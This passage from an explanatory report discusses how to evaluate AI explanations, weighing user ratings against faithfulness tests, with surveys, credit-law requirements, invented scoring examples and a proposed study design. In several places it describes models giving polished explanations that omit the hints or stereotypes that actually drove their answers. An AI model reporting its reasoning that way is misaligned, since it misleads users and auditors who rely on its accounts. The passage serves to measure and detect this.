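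The trade-off also seems at least partly avoidable. The warnings reduced unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task because they gave the reward model information that the response lacked. Part of the improvement came from the model relying less on stereotypes, which is better than having it disclose that it used them. But the researchers knew in advance which clue to remove. In ordinary use, a developer would first have to discover what had influenced the answer, and the failure on algebra shows that even knowing the clue may not be enough.

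## How should an evaluation combine ratings and faithfulness tests?

Ratings and faithfulness scores often rank explanations differently. Which should count for more depends on how people will use the explanations. A student learning about factorials and an auditor looking for discrimination in a lending model need different things from an explanation, even if both want it to be clear.

### What each purpose requires

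Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investment experience how important twelve qualities of an explanation are for different purposes. The table gives their average ratings for three of these qualities, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Purpose | Faithful to the AI | Easy to understand | Conveys the AI's uncertainty |
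|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.06 |
| Learn about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Support a decision | 4.22 | 4.07 | 4.31 |
| Find out what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

These opinions suggest that people want different things for different purposes. But they are about imagined situations, so they don't show which qualities actually help.

When an explanation is meant to teach a subject, an evaluator should measure whether it is correct, whether its sources support it, and whether the learner can later solve similar problems alone. The participants rated faithfulness second of the twelve qualities for learning, although it seems unnecessary when the lesson is that 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. They may have been thinking of a system that finds patterns in data, such as what good investments have in common. If a pattern is known only from the model, a learner given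 a false account of the model will learn the wrong pattern and can't check it in a textbook, as they could with the factorial.

For a reader checking an answer, the main measures are how many right and wrong answers they accept and how long checking takes. Citation support matters too, because a source that doesn't support the answer is no use for checking it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't verify the answer directly and can only decide whether to trust the model.

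Someone contesting a decision needs the real reasons for it, and in some cases the law requires that they be given. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data the system used and how. It suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise or intelligible explanation.

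US guidance on refusing credit, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered. They can't leave out a principal reason, and must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But they don't have to say how or why the factor counted against the applicant. An evaluator of credit-refusal notices should test whether they omit any major influence. For the European standard, the evaluator should also test whether applicants can work out what would have changed the decision.

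An audit needs several faithfulness tests and a check of whether the explanations predict the model's behaviour in new cases. Ratings can measure whether auditors find the text readable, but little else of use.

A helpful explanation that contains no true information about the model is therefore acceptable if readers can judge its content without relying on the model, and if nobody presents it as an account of how the model worked. A worked solution for 5! meets both conditions under the heading "How to solve this", but may be false under "How I got this answer". The heading matters because readers easily confuse a solution with an account of how the model reached its answer. The participants who judged exam problems did this when they said that another model's argument showed them how the AI had reached its answer.

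### Three positions on evaluation

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human approval out of faithfulness tests. They also advise against scoring explanations by their similarity to human-written ones, which reflect how people think the model should reason. An evaluation also has to work when the model is wrong, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may look nothing like what a person would write.

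Their goal is a standard for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, which makes it hard to leave users out entirely. Nobody can decide what is sufficient without knowing what users do with the explanations and how errors would affect them. Many tests also need a person or a model judge to decide whether an explanation mentions a hint. The advice to leave users out still holds in a narrower form. People can say what an explanation claims and how accurate it needs to be, but testing whether the claim is true requires evidence about the model.

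Agarwal and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the application. They consider faithfulness essential in healthcare, finance and law, and give more weight to plausibility in education, storytelling and other creative uses. In their view, a clinical system needs faithful explanations even when doctors find them implausible, because an odd explanation can reveal that the model relied on something medically irrelevant.

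But people can have different purposes within one application. A student might use an explanation of 5! to learn the method, then use it to decide whether to trust the model with 50!. An unfaithful explanation can still teach the method, but it may mislead the student about whether to trust the model. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, the experts' priorities varied with the purpose but not detectably between investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis and predicting reoffending. This is only weak evidence against Agarwal and colleagues, since all five applications have high stakes and about seven experts rated each.

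Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them, which they call actionability. For individual decisions, they suggest comparing people's accuracy, calibration, time and workload with those of a group that sees no explanation, and for group discussions, measuring whether people consider a wider range of arguments and avoid settling on a conclusion too early. They propose this partly because they think faithfulness tests suit language models poorly. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer when someone removes a comma, so a changed answer after an edit doesn't always mean that the edited fact was important.

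An explanation can be useful by coincidence, so measuring actionability alone is not enough. In Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, users make better decisions only because sensible-looking highlights happen to accompany correct answers. If an update broke that pattern, users would keep trusting sensible-looking highlights, and a study of their earlier decisions would not have revealed the risk. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness and not a substitute, yet they conclude that researchers should stop treating faithfulness and plausibility as the primary objectives. Their measures are a good addition to faithfulness tests, but the paper gives no experimental evidence for dropping those tests.

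### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two research assistants. Users give system A an average of 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and system B 3.8. To put these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the evaluator subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25. The evaluator measures citation support as citation recall, and faithfulness as the disclosure rate in a hint test. All the numbers are invented.

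| System | Rated helpfulness | Citation support | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 65 |

The evaluator could take a weighted average of the three scores, or set a minimum for faithfulness and choose the higher-rated system among those that pass.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 68.3 | 73.3 | B |
| Average with 60% on helpfulness and 20% on each of the others | 77.0 | 72.0 | A |
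| Faithfulness of at least 50, then helpfulness | Passes | Passes | A |
| Faithfulness of at least 60, then helpfulness | Fails | Passes | B |
| Faithfulness of at least 70, then helpfulness | Fails | Fails | Neither |

If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher average whenever helpfulness has more than about 47% of the weight. The way the evaluator converts the ratings can also change which system wins. With half the weight on helpfulness, A wins by 73.8 to 72.5. If the evaluator instead divides each rating by 5, the helpfulness scores become 92 and 76, and B wins by 75.5 to 74.8.

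Liao and colleagues suggest weighting criteria for each purpose by importance ratings like those in their survey, though they warn that the numbers are rough. A simplified example with only two criteria shows that this weighting can favor a system with less faithful explanations. For an audit, the survey ratings would give faithfulness 56% of the weight and ease of understanding 44%. If rated helpfulness stands in for ease of understanding, A scores 70 and B scores 67, although A's explanations omit 45% of the hints that changed its answers. People can consider both qualities important without thinking that a clear explanation makes up for a false one.

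A minimum score prevents this kind of compensation, but it can make a small difference look decisive. If A's score of 55 comes from 200 switched answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48 to 62, so the evaluator can't be sure that A's true score is below a minimum of 60. A minimum also makes sense only for a particular test and judge, because Young got quite different disclosure rates by scoring the same answers in different ways. The evaluator should choose the test and the minimum before seeing the results, based on how much harm a misleading explanation could do.

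If the scores are reported separately, there is no overall winner here, because A is ahead on helpfulness and B is ahead on the other two. Different users can then make different choices. A library whose readers often open the sources would probably choose B. A publisher that wants draft study notes and has a teacher check every line could reasonably choose A, while an auditor might reject both.

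An evaluation should by default report ratings and faithfulness results separately, and set a minimum for faithfulness where its purpose requires one. A weighted average is defensible only if the evaluator can explain why a gain on one measure makes up for a given loss on another.

### Why the correlation can change sign

Faithfulness tests take a lot of resources, so an evaluator may want to use ratings instead. Whether this works depends on how ratings correlate with the test results, and that correlation can be positive across systems but negative across explanations of the same answer.

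In this invented example, three models each answer a question, and the evaluator collects three explanations of each answer. The first is a full account that includes the unwelcome parts, such as a guess or a hint. The second leaves out some of these parts, and the third is a polished argument for the answer. Each cell gives the faithfulness score, then the helpfulness rating.

| Model | Full account | Partial account | Polished argument | Average |
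|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40, 30 | 30, 40 | 20, 50 | 30, 40 |
| Middling | 60, 50 | 50, 60 | 40, 70 | 50, 60 |
| Strong | 80, 70 | 70, 80 | 60, 90 | 70, 80 |

The correlation between faithfulness and helpfulness is +1 across the three averages, because the stronger models do better on both. It is −1 across the three explanations of any one answer, because the more polished text is less faithful. Pooling all nine explanations gives a correlation of +0.6, which hides the negative relationship within each answer.

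Someone choosing a model can use the correlation across models, and in this example the highest-rated model is also the most faithful. A developer deciding which explanation to show for a given answer needs the correlation within answers, because in this example picking the highest-rated explanation would show users the least faithful one every time. The correlation within answers also matters for training on preferences, where people typically compare responses to the same prompt.

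Such reversals, known as Simpson's paradox, also occur in real data. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, studied whether accurate translations also read naturally. In one large set of machine translations, human ratings of accuracy and fluency had a correlation of +0.39 overall, but for most source sentences, the correlation among their translations was negative. For example, one German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" used the ordinary verb for "gave" and scored 25 out of 25 for fluency but 23 for accuracy. Another used a more exact verb in a tense that Germans mostly reserve for formal writing, and scored 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency.

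Lim and colleagues recommend scoring accuracy and fluency separately for this reason. A correlation based on a handful of translations can easily be negative by chance, and the same problem affects explanations. To address it, they shuffled the scores within each sentence and checked that the real correlations were more negative than the shuffled ones.

The sign of the correlation can also depend on who produced the text. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports a negative relationship between fluency and faithfulness for human translators and a weaker, sometimes positive one for machine translation. Faithfulness here means accuracy to the original book. The positive correlation for one machine system was only 0.013. An evaluator can't assume that a correlation found with one set of models will hold for another.

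An evaluation should report both the correlation across systems, with the number of systems, and the correlation within questions, with the number of answers. Yeo and colleagues found a positive correlation across models, and Chen and colleagues found a near-zero correlation within questions. These findings are compatible, although the two studies used different measures.

### What a sound study would include

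*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answer, and some saw the answer with an explanation. The explanation was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized or four photographs of meals it classed as similar. The AI was right 75% of the time.

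People working alone were right 46% of the time, those who saw only the AI's answer 68%, and those who also saw an explanation 74%. Most of the improvement came from the answers, which would not be clear without the first two groups. People with explanations also did no better than the AI would have done alone.

When the AI was wrong, participants still answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the ingredient lists. Yet 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. An evaluator who relied on these preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though participants caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

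Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decisions from its explanations. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the photographs. Neither their accuracy nor their preferences matched the results from actual decisions. The researchers suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision but can ignore it when making their own.

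Because the AI was simulated, the study could not test whether its explanations were faithful. A study of language models could keep the same structure and add faithfulness in these steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers and plant a hint in each, favouring the right answer in half of them and a wrong answer in the rest. Keep the cases where the hint changes the model's answer.
2. Prepare two explanations of each answer that match in length and style. One names the hint as a reason, and the other leaves it out. Include the model's own explanation as well.
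3. Run at least two faithfulness tests that change different things, and apply them to the same explanations that people will rate.
4. For each question, randomly show participants one of the explanations or only the answer. Give everyone access to the sources and record who opens them.
5. Ask participants to accept or reject the answer before they rate the explanation. Have a separate group make the decisions without rating anything, in case the rating questions make people read more carefully.
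6. Have several people rate each explanation, and report how far they agree.

The explanations that leave out the hint can be used to check both measures. If a faithfulness test can't distinguish them from the ones that name it, its scores for the model's own explanations mean little. If people rate both versions equally, their ratings don't reflect this kind of faithfulness. Other checks should be used too, because this one covers only omitted hints. Sun describes two other sources of explanations whose faithfulness is at least partly known: reasoning traces labelled by experts, and tasks designed so that the model's output shows which intermediate steps it must have computed. Sun warns that results from such special cases may not carry over to other tasks.

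Raters need access to the sources because otherwise they can only guess whether the citations support the claims. In a fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, people generally regarded the evidence as the most reliable basis for checking an AI's verdict.

Readers need to know how much the raters agreed to correct the correlation for noisy ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and the faithfulness scores have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as only about 0.24.

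The study also needs enough participants. If one explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each participant judges ten wrong answers, and two judgements by the same person correlate at 0.1, they need about 670 judgements per group, or 67 people.

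### What to do with each combination of scores

With both measures on the same explanations, an evaluator can use the combination of scores to decide what to investigate next.

| Rated helpfulness | Faithfulness | Possible reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation is clear and accurate about the model | Whether the answer is right and people reject it when it is wrong |
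| High | Low | It is a good account of the subject, or a convincing cover for the real reason | What it claims to describe, and what influences it omits |
| Low | High | It is badly written, or the real reason is unwelcome | Whether ratings rise when someone rewrites it without changing its claims |
| Low | Low | It is a poor explanation, or the measures are unreliable | Whether both measures work on explanations of known faithfulness |

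An explanation with a high rating and low faithfulness may only need a different label. For example, a worked solution that teaches factorials well can stay if the product stops presenting it as the model's own reasoning. But if the explanation hides the influence of a stereotype, the developer also has to address that influence.

If a faithful explanation has a low rating because it is too long or uses jargon, rewriting it is reasonable, provided that someone repeats the faithfulness tests on the new text. But if an applicant objects that the age of their car is an absurd reason to refuse a loan, the lender should reconsider the model, because a more agreeable explanation would only hide the problem.
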